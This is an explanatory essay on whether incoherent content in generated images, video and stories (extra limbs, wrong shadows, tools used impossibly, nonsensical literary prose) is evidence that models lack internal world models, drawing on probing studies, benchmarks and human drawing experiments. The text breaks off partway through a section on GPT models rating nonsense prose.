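# Generated images, stories and video that look right but make no sense, as evidence about what models represent

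## The errors and the inference drawn from them

Generative models are programs trained on large collections of images, text or video to produce new ones. Their output often has the right look and mood, but the things in it don't fit together. A picture of a candlelit dinner may have warm light, soft shadows and two tender faces, but also an arm on the tablecloth that belongs to neither diner. A short story may keep up a mournful tone for a page as a widow shuts up her house, then have her late husband carry the suitcases out to the car. These two examples are invented, but they illustrate a familiar type of error. *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* (Chen and Zhu, 2026), a survey of AI systems that simulate environments, gives the example of a video in which a glass shatters before anything hits it.

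Affect cues are the features of an output that convey its mood, such as lighting, facial expression, colour or tone of voice. Content is what the output depicts or asserts, including objects and their relations, and events and their causes. A mismatch error is an output whose affect cues and style are right but whose content is incoherent or impossible. "Affect-content mismatch" describes such cases but is not an established term, so the relevant research is spread across several fields, from image forensics to the study of neural networks' internal workings.

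Many people conclude from these errors that the programs have no internal model of the world and only imitate surface features. Whether that follows depends on how the programs work, what "model of the world" means, and how often a system that does represent a scene would still make such errors.

### How the programs produce their output

Image generators, video generators and language models are all neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose adjustable numbers come from training. A network's activations are the numbers its inner layers compute while processing a particular input. If a network represents the layout of a scene while drawing it, that representation must be somewhere in its activations.

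Many image and video generators are diffusion models. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until an image or video remains. To train one, engineers take a real picture x₀, mix it with random noise ε in a proportion that depends on the step t, and feed the network the result:

xₜ = aₜx₀ + bₜε

At low t the picture dominates, and at high t there is almost nothing left but noise. The network receives xₜ, the step number and a caption. In the common version, its training score depends on how closely it predicts ε. A predicted noise ε̂ also implies a guess about the finished picture, since one can solve the equation for it:

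x̂₀ = (xₜ − bₜε̂) / aₜ

This guess is the clean-sample estimate. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise, computes the estimate, takes a small step towards it and repeats, often a few dozen times. The first estimates are blurs that settle the layout and colours, and later ones add detail. The training score is an average over all the numbers in the picture and has no term for arms, so a misplaced arm counts only as a patch of wrong numbers.

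Most diffusion models work on a latent, a compressed code of the image or video, and a separate network turns the finished latent into pixels. The first versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, compressed a 512 by 512 pixel picture into a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers in each cell, one forty-eighth as many numbers as in the original picture.

Video generators work on a clip's latent, a compressed encoding of the clip. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares them with hand-built simulators, which keep a short list of variables (the state) and a rule that computes the next state from the current one and any action taken. Most video generators have no such list. The sequence of frames serves as the state, and the rule is whatever the network computes to get from some frames to others. Some of these networks also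 process all the frames of a clip together, so later frames influence earlier ones. A glass that breaks too soon is therefore less surprising in their output than in a simulation that only runs forward.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A poorly chosen token stays in the text and the rest continues from it, although models that first write a draft or a chain of reasoning can correct some errors before the final version.

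### What probes and interventions can establish

Researchers have two main tools for finding out what a network represents. One is the probe, a small classifier or regression trained to predict some property from the activations. For the dinner picture, one could generate thousands of similar pictures, record the activations at some step, label each picture with the number of arms at the table, and train the probe to predict that number. If a weighted sum of the activations is enough to predict a property, the property is linearly decodable. Researchers usually prefer such simple probes because a more powerful one might work out the answer itself from information that the network never combined.

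The other tool is causal intervention, which means changing activations on purpose to see whether the output changes as predicted. In a well-known case from 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found a single neuron whose value tracked how favourable the review was. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) use this case in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* to show what a probe leaves out, since reading the neuron established only that the information was there. Radford's group then held the neuron at a fixed value while the network wrote, and the text came out negative at zero and positive at one. Steering is a related intervention in which the researcher adds a chosen direction to the activations to push the output towards some property.

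A successful probe does not show that a model uses the information the probe finds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, classes probing results as correlational and notes that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation reads. Nor does a successful probe show that the network computed the information, which may have been easy to read in the input. Li and colleagues note that a linear map can recover a rough picture of such things as gender and the relation of countries to capitals from plain counts of which words occur near which others. A fair test therefore runs the same probe on the raw input, or on a network with random weights. For diffusion models, the model's own clean-sample estimate is a further baseline.

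*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) shows that probing activations and copying them between runs can give opposite results for the same part of a model. Huang and Chang trained an image classifier to count black squares and rectangles, from one to ten, until it made no mistakes on test images. The classifier cuts an image into patches and carries one set of activations for each patch, plus a summary set from which it computes its answer. They probed every set for the count, and also copied activations from a run on one image into a run on another to see where this changed the answer. In the final layers, the probes recovered the count from the object patches with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those activations did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly on the same patches, but copying a single object's activations from a two-object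 image into a one-object image changed the answer from one to two.

So probes can find information that has no effect and miss information that has one. The copying experiments are also limited, as Huang and Chang say, because they show that some activations influence the answer but not that those activations carry the right count. With three or four objects, copying often moved the answer towards the other image's count without reaching it.

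A small study of a language model supports the same conclusion. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Google's Gemma 2 to judge factual statements wrongly, split its activations into about 16,000 features, and deleted small groups of them. Deleting features that mattered both to a truth probe and to the model's answer changed up to 27% of the answers. Deleting features to which the probe gave weight but the answer was less sensitive changed 6%, and deleting random features changed 1%. The study covers only one model and one kind of question, but the probe was good by the usual standard and its weights were still a poor guide to which features drove the output.

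### Three meanings of "world model"

A world model is a system's internal representation of a situation's state and rules, which the system uses to produce or predict what happens. People who disagree about whether a generator has a world model are often arguing about different parts of this definition.

In the weakest sense, a model represents a situation if its activations contain information about it. In Li and colleagues' more precise definition, the world produces an input, which the network turns into activations and then an output. The activations contain a world model if a simple function, such as a linear one, maps them onto a simplified version of the world, much as a floor plan simplifies a living room. To exclude trivial cases, they also require that the function not work equally well on the raw input and that the task not directly demand the information. For example, finding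 sentiment in the activations of a network whose task is to report sentiment would not count.

A stronger meaning requires the model to use the representation. The output has to depend on the represented situation, so that changing the representation changes the output in the way one would predict from the simplified world. Li and colleagues allow this dependence to be partial. A representation may govern only one aspect of the output, or it may operate only on a certain range of inputs, which they suspect is the most one can hope to find in a general-purpose system. The output may also depend partly on cruder rules of thumb.

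Generality is the most demanding criterion. It requires the system to have rules that still hold in new cases, including those unlike its training examples (out of distribution). Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested for it with planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a network on simulated orbits until it could predict the paths of planets in solar systems that were not in its training data. They then trained it a little further, on a small set of examples, to output the gravitational force on each planet. A network that had learned Newton's laws should have needed only a few examples. This one predicted the forces poorly, and the law of gravity implied by its answers varied with the sample of solar systems. Vafa and colleagues compare this with Kepler, who could predict where a planet would be without the laws that Newton later supplied.

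Presence, use and generality can occur separately, even in a single picture. For the diners, presence would mean that a probe can read from the activations which arm belongs to whom. Use would mean that editing this information moves or removes an arm. Generality would mean that the rule of two arms per person holds for a banquet seen from the ceiling as well as for the portraits common in the training set. Good output guarantees none of them. Li and colleagues point out that a lookup table could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from the list of moves, and that calling such a table a model of the game would be unhelpful.

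### The inference and its rivals

When a generated scene is wrong, people commonly infer that the model does not represent the scene. Chen and Zhu give a careful version of this inference. They separate perceptual hallucinations, such as blurred textures or inconsistent lighting, from dynamical hallucinations, in which a plausible-looking video violates a law of nature, as when a glass shatters early. They regard perceptual hallucinations as aesthetic failures, but in safety-critical settings they call a dynamical one "a breakdown of causal reasoning".

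In much of their survey, Chen and Zhu argue that realistic video does not prove that a generator has captured how things move and break. That argument is sound, but it does not make an unrealistic event good evidence that a representation is missing. Chen and Zhu judge a world model by whether someone could plan with it, and by that standard the glass that shatters early is a failure whatever the activations contain. A claim about the activations needs more support, because the error has at least four other possible explanations.

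One possible explanation for an error is that the network encoded the prompt incorrectly. Given a request for two friends under an umbrella, one of them waving, a network might encode the waving without tying it to either friend, and an extra hand could then appear in a scene whose anatomy the network otherwise represents well. If so, rewording the request should often fix the error. The prompt also makes successes harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues remark that when an apple falls in a generated video, it is unclear whether the physics of the scene or the words of the prompt made it fall.

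The generator may also contain the knowledge without using it, as with the count in the final-layer patches of Huang and Chang's classifier. A probe would then find the knowledge in the activations, but editing those activations would not change the picture. Accepting this explanation means conceding a good deal to the sceptic, because the generator would have a world model only in the sense that the knowledge is present, not in the sense that it is used.

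Sampling can also introduce errors. Suppose a story contains fifty points at which a wrong word would contradict the plot, and at each point the language model gives 98% of the probability to words that fit. If the draws are independent, the chance that all fifty words fit is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. Nearly two stories in three would contain a contradiction, even though the model strongly favoured words that fit at every point. Drawing new samples from the same prompt, or always taking the most likely word, would show whether sampling caused the error.

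Finally, training may have rewarded something else. The psychologist Chaz Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) discusses image classifiers that called a cat an elephant when an experimenter gave it the texture of elephant skin. The networks seemed unable to recognise shapes. Robert Geirhos and colleagues then built a training set in which texture was useless as a clue, and networks trained on it used shape instead. Firestone takes this to mean that the original networks could have used shape all along, but their training did not require it. The experiment supports the slightly weaker conclusion that this kind of network can learn shapes. The new training may have created that ability, so it remains unclear whether the original networks already represented shapes.

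### How much one error is worth

Bayes' rule shows what the rivals do to the inference. Let "missing" stand for the hypothesis that the representation is absent, and "present" for the alternative. After an error, the probability that the representation is missing is

P(missing | error) = P(error | missing) P(missing) / [P(error | missing) P(missing) + P(error | present) P(present)]

Suppose a model is equally likely to have or lack the representation before we see the error, and that a model without it would make the error with probability 0.9. If a model with the representation would make the error only 5% of the time, then the probability that a model that made the error lacks the representation is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.025), or about 0.95. People reason roughly this way when they see a three-armed couple and conclude that the program has no idea what a body is.

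If a model with the representation instead makes the error 60% of the time, the result is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 0.6. With the same picture and starting odds, the error now raises the estimate only from 0.5 to 0.6.

The rival explanations all affect the chance of the error when the representation is present. Nobody can determine that chance from the picture. A value of 0.6 is plausible, since sampling alone produced 0.64 in the story with fifty risky words, but the chance may be far lower for other errors. The numbers in the example are illustrative, and much of the experimental work on generators in effect tests which values are realistic.

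With the 0.6 figure, a coherent picture is stronger evidence than an incoherent one. A model with the representation produces a coherent picture 40% of the time and a model without it 10%, a ratio of four to one in favour of the representation being present. An incoherent picture gives a ratio of only three to two in favour of its being missing. This advantage shrinks if the generator could have copied the coherent picture from its training set. Several errors together may also be weaker evidence than their number suggests. Five independent errors at three to two would raise the probability that the representation is missing from 0.5 to about 0.88, but errors from a single generator tend to share a cause. If the sampler caused the first error, it probably caused the other four, and they add very little evidence.

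The chance of the error also depends on what kind of world model the system is claimed to have. A system with general rules that it actually applies should rarely put a third arm on a table, so the error is strong evidence against that claim. A system that merely contains some world model could still make the error often, so the same picture may be only weak evidence against the claim that a world model is present.

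### The same inference applied to people

People are a useful test because they also produce scenes that could not work, yet nobody doubts that they have world models. In 2006 the psychologist Rebecca Lawson, in *The science of cycology*, gave 81 visitors and students at the University of Liverpool a sketch of a bicycle with parts missing and asked them to draw in the pedals, the chain and the rest of the frame. Few of them cycled much, but nearly all such participants in her experiments had learned to ride. She counted only errors that would have seriously impaired the bicycle, and 44% of people made at least one. Some drew the frame joining the two wheels, so the bicycle could not steer, and many looped the chain around both wheels.

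These people could ride, avoid traffic and predict what happens when a cyclist brakes, so it would be absurd to conclude from their drawings alone that they had no model of how objects work. Yet people reason this way about image generators.

Lawson tested whether bad drawing explained the errors and decided it did not. When participants had to pick the correct bicycle out of four pictures, 40% still chose wrongly at least once. A second group did no better after being told to think about what the pedals and the chain do. Only 9% of 68 cycling experts made a drawing error, so the task itself was not too hard, and errors fell to 16% when non-experts could look at a real bicycle while drawing. Lawson concluded that most people have a shallow understanding of the bicycle and do not store the path of the chain, perhaps because they can always look at a real one.

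Human vision has similar gaps. *Perceiving Illumination Inconsistencies in Scenes* (Ostrovsky, Cavanagh and Sinha, 2001; journal version 2005) examined how well people notice inconsistent lighting. In one display, every cube but one was lit from the same direction. Observers took about eight seconds on average to find the odd cube, and they were wrong 30% of the time. Painters had relied on this tolerance for centuries. In Fra Carnevale's *The Birth of the Virgin* (1467), the people in the foreground cast deep shadows and those on the plaza behind them cast none, yet hardly anyone notices. A shadow apparently has to be darker than its surroundings to pass as a shadow, but its shape, colour and direction can be wrong.

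Human viewers notice an extra arm at once but miss an impossible shadow, so a collection of mismatch errors gathered by eye partly reflects which errors people are good at noticing.

Firestone's paper distinguishes competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when prompted to show that knowledge. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. Yet in experiments that don't require them to control their hands, they look longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface, so their clumsiness limited their performance and hid their competence. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the distinction to language models, and *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank in which incidental demands of a task masked what a model could do.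 Image generators face such a demand constantly. A person who is unsure where the chain goes can leave it out or smudge it, but a diffusion model has to fill every part of the canvas.

The distinction could be used to excuse any failure, since one can always imagine a hidden competence behind it. Firestone proposes identifying the constraint that might be hiding the competence, removing it and testing again. Sometimes the failure persists. Chimpanzees do not learn spoken English, which might be because of their vocal tracts, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. Firestone also cites nine image networks from the late 2010s that learned to tell whether one shape enclosed another but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. He regards this as a real gap in competence.

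A sceptic about generators could reply that if people draw broken bicycles because they know little about bicycles, then errors of this kind can reveal missing knowledge in people too. A generator that draws a third arm may lack knowledge of bodies, much as Lawson's participants lacked knowledge of chains. Lawson's own checks support this reply, but only a narrow conclusion follows from them. Her participants lacked one fact about one machine, which they largely got right once they could see a real bicycle, and they had a working knowledge of objects in general. Even that narrow conclusion depended on the four-picture test, the experts and the real bicycle as well as the drawings.

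## Mood and scene errors in generated images

Researchers have mostly studied the mood of generated pictures separately from their content. They test whether a picture evokes the emotion in its prompt, or they look for errors in bodies, writing, shadows and the way objects are used.

### Whether the mood matches the prompt

Image generators sometimes get the mood wrong. *Generating Fearful Images* (Mehta and Buntain, 2024) compared the emotions in prompts with those in the resulting images. It used DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts that users typed into Stable Diffusion and the images it produced. One classifier, trained on 118,102 images with emotion labels, assigned each image one of eight emotions. A separate classifier classified the emotions in the prompts.

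Excitement was the most common emotion in the prompts, with an average share of 43%, while fear had 5%. In the pictures, fear was the most common at 33%, and excitement dropped to 7%. When GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, generated new pictures for 200 of the prompts, fear rose to 38%.

The size of this skew is uncertain because the two classifiers worked differently. The text classifier could find several weak emotions in one prompt. The image classifier assigned each picture one of eight emotions and had no neutral option, so even a picture of an empty corridor got an emotion label. Mehta and Buntain checked 200 of the image labels themselves and accepted 86%, including some they doubted. A stricter check would be to run the image classifier on pictures that human artists made from the same prompts, which would show how much of the fear comes from the classifier.

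In *Evaluating the alignment of AI with human emotions*, Lomas, van der Maden and colleagues (2025) used human judges instead. They had DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 and the first Stable Diffusion draw people and robots expressing ten emotions, including gratitude and resentment. Twenty-four people rated how well each of the 240 pictures fitted its emotion, from 0 to 10. The team concluded that generators can express emotions well, though unevenly. The choice of generator affected the ratings far more than the choice of emotion did (effect sizes of 0.62 and 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1). The pictures date from 2022 and 2023, so the ratings are weak evidence about current models.

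A picture can do well on such a test by following a stereotype. *Emotion stereotypes in generative AI*, a page on psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's How Emotions Are Made website, records what Midjourney and DALL-E drew for the prompt "an angry person" in February 2024 and classes the results as stereotypes. According to the page, angry people in Western cultures scowl only about 35% of the time, and about half of all scowls come from people who are not angry. The page used only one prompt per system, so it is an illustration rather than a measurement. Still, its figures show how a viewer could accept a generated scowl as anger even though angry people usually don't scowl.

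### Whether a mood needs a reason

Much of a picture's mood depends on its light and colour. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EmoScene*, labelled 1.2 million images for emotion and measured their brightness, colour and texture. In a sample of these, they subtracted the average for each kind of scene and each source, so that a surplus of night-time streets among the fearful pictures, for example, could not create a false link. Fearful pictures were still 0.80 standard deviations darker than average. Sad ones were 0.36 standard deviations darker and 0.28 less saturated. But brightness correlated with pleasantness at only 0.18 and saturation at 0.22, so each accounts for less than 5% of the variation in pleasantness.

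The same team built a controller, AffectCtrl, that changes the mood of a picture without retraining the image generator. The generator, Stable Diffusion XL, turns a prompt into numbers before drawing, and AffectCtrl adds a learned correction to those numbers based on five settings: pleasantness, arousal, dominance (roughly, a sense of being in control), brightness and saturation. On 132 neutral prompts, the requested pleasantness correlated at 0.765 with an automatic rater's pleasantness scores for the pictures. In the sample pictures, the scene stayed recognisable as the mood changed. The settings interfere with one another somewhat. Four people judged 100 images made with the full set of controls, and a majority accepted only 63.

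This procedure doesn't require information about why anyone would be afraid or content. Dark pictures tend to be fearful, and a generator can reproduce that pattern just as it reproduces the pattern that grass is usually green. He and colleagues also examined 297 images that break the usual link between light and mood, such as candlelit dinners, which are dark and pleasant. To get these right, a generator must connect the mood with the things in the scene as well as with the brightness. It could still do this by reproducing a regularity, since candles, a laid table and two people leaning together usually go with tenderness.

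A generator has to take account of the reason for a feeling when the same objects in the same light could justify different feelings. For example, if two runners cross a finishing line a step apart, the one in front should look elated and the one behind should not, although their bodies, clothes and surroundings are nearly the same. A good test would describe the event without naming the emotion and check whether the faces change when the finishing order does. Lomas's team named the emotion in every prompt, so their high ratings show that a generator can draw gratitude on request, but not whether it would draw gratitude on the face of someone who has just received help.

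*TerraVis* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a study of implausible details in generated images, describes a case closer to this test. In one stylised picture, several mice stand calmly beside a cat. The human raters found nothing wrong with it, but the automatic checker flagged the mice because prey should flee or show fear. This is a mismatch error in the strict sense, because the mood is peaceful but the mice have no reason to be calm. It is weak evidence that the generator lacks knowledge about cats, though, because illustrated stories often show mice like these and the generator may have followed the genre.

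### Hands, limbs and writing

Errors in bodies are the best known. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Composition Doesn't Add Up*, used Midjourney, Imagen and FLUX to generate 600 pictures from deliberately complicated prompts with several people or objects in contact. Participants clicked on every defect they saw and chose a reason, such as a wrong number of fingers. Excluding unreliable participants left 23. By majority verdict, 18 of the roughly 300 pictures of people or hands (about 6%) were free of defects, compared with 136 of the roughly 300 pictures of objects or scenes (about 45%).

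Those numbers come from hard prompts and participants who were looking for faults. The definition of a defect was also broad, and many of Imagen's pictures failed because they looked computer-generated, which is a fault of style.

Anatomy has improved on more ordinary prompts. Fu and colleagues tested five generators on 1,800 prompts, using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to check each picture for 18 kinds of fault. GPT-5.5 found impossible anatomy in pictures from the two weaker models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image, and none in those from FLUX.2, GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Nano Banana Pro. That count of zero is too low. All three human raters gave the lowest possible score to a FLUX.2 picture of children, and a manual review confirmed distorted hands and arms that GPT-5.5 had missed. Overall, GPT-5.5 flagged only about half of the pictures in which most raters saw a fault.

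The raters found faults in 49% of the pictures from one set of prompts and 70% from the other. The second figure overstates the problem, because many prompts in that set describe things like live dragons, and the scoring rules required raters to mark a dragon as a fault even when the user had asked for one.

Garbled writing has lasted longer. It was among the three most common faults for every generator on both sets of prompts, and the most common in six of the ten combinations of generator and prompt set. These rankings only compare faults within each model, so they do not show how often the faults occurred. The checker also picked up tiny illegible print that people overlooked.

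Language Log's *More on GPT-5 pseudo-text in graphics* shows a sequence of pictures that GPT-5 made in August 2025, when the linguist Mark Liberman wanted an illustration for a talk on literary studies. The first picture had a stack of books, one of them labelled in no known alphabet. As he asked for changes, the labels on the spines became "Jonis Joyce" and "Tohi Morrison", although GPT-5 spelled the names correctly in its written replies. A further attempt produced "SMAKESPEARE". Liberman then asked for a woman instead of a man, without mentioning the spelling, and the titles came out right.

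The system had the correct spellings, since it typed them, and the last picture shows that it could also draw them. The final request added no information about spelling, so chance in the sampling, or some incidental effect of the wording, explains the earlier errors better than missing knowledge does. One of the pictures contained an open book with three leaves, which Liberman called a problem "with common-sense knowledge" and not with writing. He may be right, but the spelling errors looked just as much like ignorance until another attempt got them right.

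### Shadows and perspective

Errors in shadows and converging lines are harder to see than a sixth finger, and the main study of these errors used classifiers to find them. Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, collected 525,000 photographs of rooms and streets, captioned them with software, and gave the captions to image generators, mainly Kandinsky 3, to produce pictures of similar scenes.

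A classifier given the pixels can often identify a generated picture by faint traces in its texture that are unrelated to geometry. Sarkar's team therefore first trained such a classifier to filter the pictures. For the hardest tests, they kept only those it misclassified or classified with low confidence.

They then trained three more classifiers without giving them the pixels. One received only the outlines of objects and their shadows. Another received a map of how each point in the picture lies relative to the horizon and the vanishing points, where parallel lines appear to meet. The third received the straight line segments. The team measured each classifier's area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it gives a randomly chosen generated picture a higher "generated" score than a randomly chosen real one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

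On indoor pictures where the pixel classifier did about as well as chance, with an AUC of 0.51, the line classifier reached 0.82. On outdoor pictures, the perspective classifier reached 0.84. On a mix of indoor and outdoor scenes, the perspective and shadow classifiers each reached 0.80. The classifiers also worked on pictures from generators they had not trained on, including DALL-E 3 and Adobe Firefly, but not on pictures from DeepFloyd.

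These scores show that the geometry of generated pictures differed from that of photographs, but a difference need not be an error. If a generator showed rooms from straight ahead more often than photographs do, a classifier could detect its pictures from their lines even if every line were correct. Sarkar and colleagues found that simple statistics of the geometric features beat chance, although the trained classifiers did better. They also mapped which parts of a picture most influenced a classifier, and some of these maps highlighted real mistakes, such as two chairs whose shadows came from different lights. The pictures therefore contained some errors, but the AUC does not measure how common they were.

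The paper argues that correct shadows and perspective require precise coordination between distant parts of a picture, and that the generators of the time could not achieve this. It guesses that the remedy would be a different design, not more data. It also cites studies that found depth and surface orientation represented inside image generators, and suggests that the models cannot fully use this information to make accurate pictures. If so, the models have at least part of the relevant knowledge, which is a milder claim than the paper's subtitle, which says that generative models "don't know Projective Geometry".

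It is hard to say how much shadows have improved since, because automatic graders are poor at judging them. *Where Did the Light Come From?* (2026) tested whether vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, could choose between a picture with the correct shadow and a copy whose shadow pointed the wrong way. Of 19 openly available models, 11 gave the same answer, A or B, in at least 90% of trials, whichever picture was correct. The models did much better when the rival picture had no shadow at all, so they could detect that a shadow was missing but not that it fell in the wrong place.

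GPT-5.5, which did the checking for TerraVis, may be better than openly available models at spotting inconsistent light. But human raters are also bad at this, as the experiments with cubes showed. A low count of shadow errors may therefore be due as much to graders missing errors as to the pictures having few.

### A book in place of a hammer

A picture can have well-formed bodies and correct shadows but show an action that could not work. *TAILOR* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tests generators on such actions using 80 everyday tasks with tools. Each task comes with its usual tool, two unusual tools that would do the job and two that could not. For example, a coin can turn a screw because its rigid edge transmits the force, but a sponge cannot cut a carrot. A generator that has learned only that hammers go with nails should do well with the usual tool but worse with a suitable substitute.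 The drop should be smaller if the generator has learned what makes a hammer work.

Half of the prompts asked the generator to work out what would happen, and the other half stated the result and asked for a picture of it. Human raters checked each picture against a list that included whether the object ended up in the right state and whether the force went through a suitable part of the tool. Each cell in the table gives the average share of checks that an image generator passed, first for prompts that left out the result and then for prompts that stated it.

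| Image generator | Usual tool | Unusual but suitable tool | Unsuitable tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2 | 78% / 76% | 55% / 60% | 51% / 55% |
| GPT-Image-1 | 75% / 79% | 52% / 57% | 48% / 52% |
| Qwen-Image | 70% / 74% | 48% / 52% | 43% / 47% |
| Z-Image | 50% / 51% | 27% / 30% | 28% / 25% |

Scores from an automatic judge were lower but followed the same pattern. Google's Nano Banana 2 was the strongest overall of the image models tested. GPT-Image-1 was an old model by the time the benchmark appeared in June 2026, so its scores may not reflect OpenAI's current models.

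In a typical failure with an unusual tool, a book that should drive in a nail only appears near it. The book may look rigid, as it should, but its flat side applies no visible force, and sometimes the book bends. With unsuitable tools, the most common failure is to show the tool working, such as a sponge slicing a carrot. Li, Hong and colleagues conclude that current models "largely memorize interaction templates" and do not reason about the properties of objects.

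The drop of more than 20 points between usual and unusual tools is good evidence that the generators don't apply a general rule whenever it is relevant. It is less clear whether the drop shows that they lack knowledge of physics. If their only difficulty were working out what a book does to a nail, stating the result in the prompt should have removed most of the gap. But the gap hardly changed for three of the four models, and for Nano Banana 2 it shrank from 23 points to 16. Much of the difficulty is therefore in drawing an unfamiliar action, even when the prompt gives the outcome.

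The paper also describes a milder form of the same error with ordinary tools, in which a hammer is in the right position above a nail that has not gone in. A lack of examples of hammers and nails is not a plausible explanation. A still picture shows one moment, and this one could show the moment before the blow. The same could be true of the picture of the book beside its nail, but it would not explain a book that bends.

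### What a falling error rate shows

An error rate can fall for several reasons, and only some of them involve a better representation. A model that draws five fingers may therefore have no better idea of a hand than one that draws six, so a sixth finger alone doesn't prove that a model has no idea of a hand.

Developers can train a generator directly against the errors that people complain about. *Towards Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (2026) describes one method, which damages the anatomy in copies of pictures of people and trains a generator to prefer the undamaged version of each pair. The share of generated pictures with faulty anatomy fell substantially, including on prompts that the training had not used, so the model learned something that transfers. It may have acquired new knowledge of bodies or only begun to use knowledge it already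 had. Geirhos's retrained classifiers left the same uncertainty about shapes.

A generator can also make fewer mistakes by drawing simpler scenes. For example, a picture with no visible hands can't have malformed fingers. On the larger of Fu's two sets of prompts, both the human raters and the automatic checker ranked FLUX.2 first for plausibility, ahead of GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana Pro, but Fu and colleagues noticed that it often drew simpler scenes.

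Objects passing through each other, objects hanging in the air, wrong responses to heat, and light without a source each made up less than 4% of the faults in the same study. These errors were rare because few of the prompts involved situations where they could occur, so Fu's team warns against concluding that the models have mastered them.

A falling error rate refutes the claim that generators of a certain kind can never get something right, and it counts against the view that the malformed hands of 2022 revealed a permanent limit. The improvement is better evidence about representation when it extends to cases that are rare in training data. If a new model raised its score with hammers from 78% to 90%, greater familiarity with hammers would be enough to explain it. If the model also closed the gap between its scores with the hammer and the book, the improvement would be much harder to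 explain without some general grasp of what makes a tool work.

Progress on spatial relations has been large but uneven. *Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?* (2026) tests whether objects are positioned relative to one another as requested and face the right way. GPT-Image-2 beat GPT-Image-1 on 17 of the 19 reported scores, often by 30 points or more, but GPT-Image-2's scores still ranged from about 27 to 88.

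### How striking examples bias the record

Most people know these errors from pictures that someone thought worth sharing. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people create 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. If only one in a million had an extra arm, there would be 4,000 new examples every week, so even a program that almost never makes the mistake can produce plenty of examples to share.

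How an example was chosen affects how strong it is as evidence. Suppose a model with a good representation of bodies draws a third arm once in a million pictures, and a model without one does so once in a hundred. A third arm in a single randomly chosen picture is then ten thousand times as likely if the second model drew it, so it strongly favours that model. But if users look through billions of pictures and post the worst, a third arm will almost certainly turn up whichever model they are using, so the posted picture doesn't favour either.

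The way examples are selected also distorts which errors seem common. *SalArt-VQA* (2026), a benchmark for testing whether vision-language models understand faults in generated pictures, includes only faults that are easy to see. In its Midjourney pictures, these were mostly in hands and limbs. That selection suits the benchmark's purpose, but it isn't evidence that generators have trouble mainly with hands, because they may have as much trouble with shadows.

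Examples also go out of date quickly. In autumn 2026, OpenAI released two image models newer than the ones in these studies. *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) advertises "more natural lighting and richer textures", which improve affect cues but do not necessarily make the content more coherent.

Lomas's team guarded against selection bias by fixing the prompts in advance, generating a set number of pictures for each in a single run, and keeping them all.

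## Stories with a literary tone and incoherent content

Language models make a similar error in prose. In August 2025, Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, criticised OpenAI's newly released GPT-5 for writing fiction that sounded literary but made little sense. In one of his examples, set at a recording desk, a red light "promised truth" and the coffee beside it had already stamped that truth on the desk with a brown ring.

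The sentence has several marks of literary prose. A lamp is the subject of a verb that normally needs a person, it promises an abstraction, and a homely detail follows. Each image also has a plausible association. A recording light means that a machine will keep what people say, and the ring under a coffee cup looks a bit like an official stamp. But the images are hard to combine. If the light only promises truth, there is nothing yet to stamp. The stamp might certify the truth, cancel it or (since it is a coffee stain) dirty it, and each would be a different joke. A generous reader can settle on the last one, but nothing in the sentence favours it.

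A strange comparison can still make sense. In another GPT-5 story, a loudspeaker offers to "improve" the narrator's brother, and the narrator objects, feeling "like an insect yelling at a microscope". The comparison fits because an insect under a microscope is tiny, exposed and impossible to hear, which is roughly the narrator's situation. Readers can reasonably disagree about cases like these, but almost everyone would agree that a third arm in a generated image of a person is a mistake.

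Heilig picked his examples because they were bad, so they are weak evidence of how common the fault is. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, a 2025 study of creativity in text, raters judged whether expressions made sense in context. They rejected only 12 of Claude's expressions and 43 of GPT-5's, so few that the study had to keep them all in its analysis. These are counts, not rates, but outright nonsense was evidently uncommon.

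The stylistic cues are more widespread. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) found that leading models overuse rare word sequences, nouns turned into verbs, and inanimate subjects, such as a light that promises something. It studied conversations and essays, and the effects were smaller in the essays. Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026), in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, argue that language models produce kitsch because of how developers train them. Readers in their study found generated stories kitschier than human ones, once the analysis allowed for what each reader meant by the word. Kitsch can be coherent, so this result concerns tone more than content.

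### How GPT models rated nonsense

Heilig also tested whether GPT models rate such prose highly. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, describes the experiment. Heilig began with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions by adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon. He asked the models to score the versions out of 10 for literary quality, and repeated the tests many times on models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the latest in March 2026.

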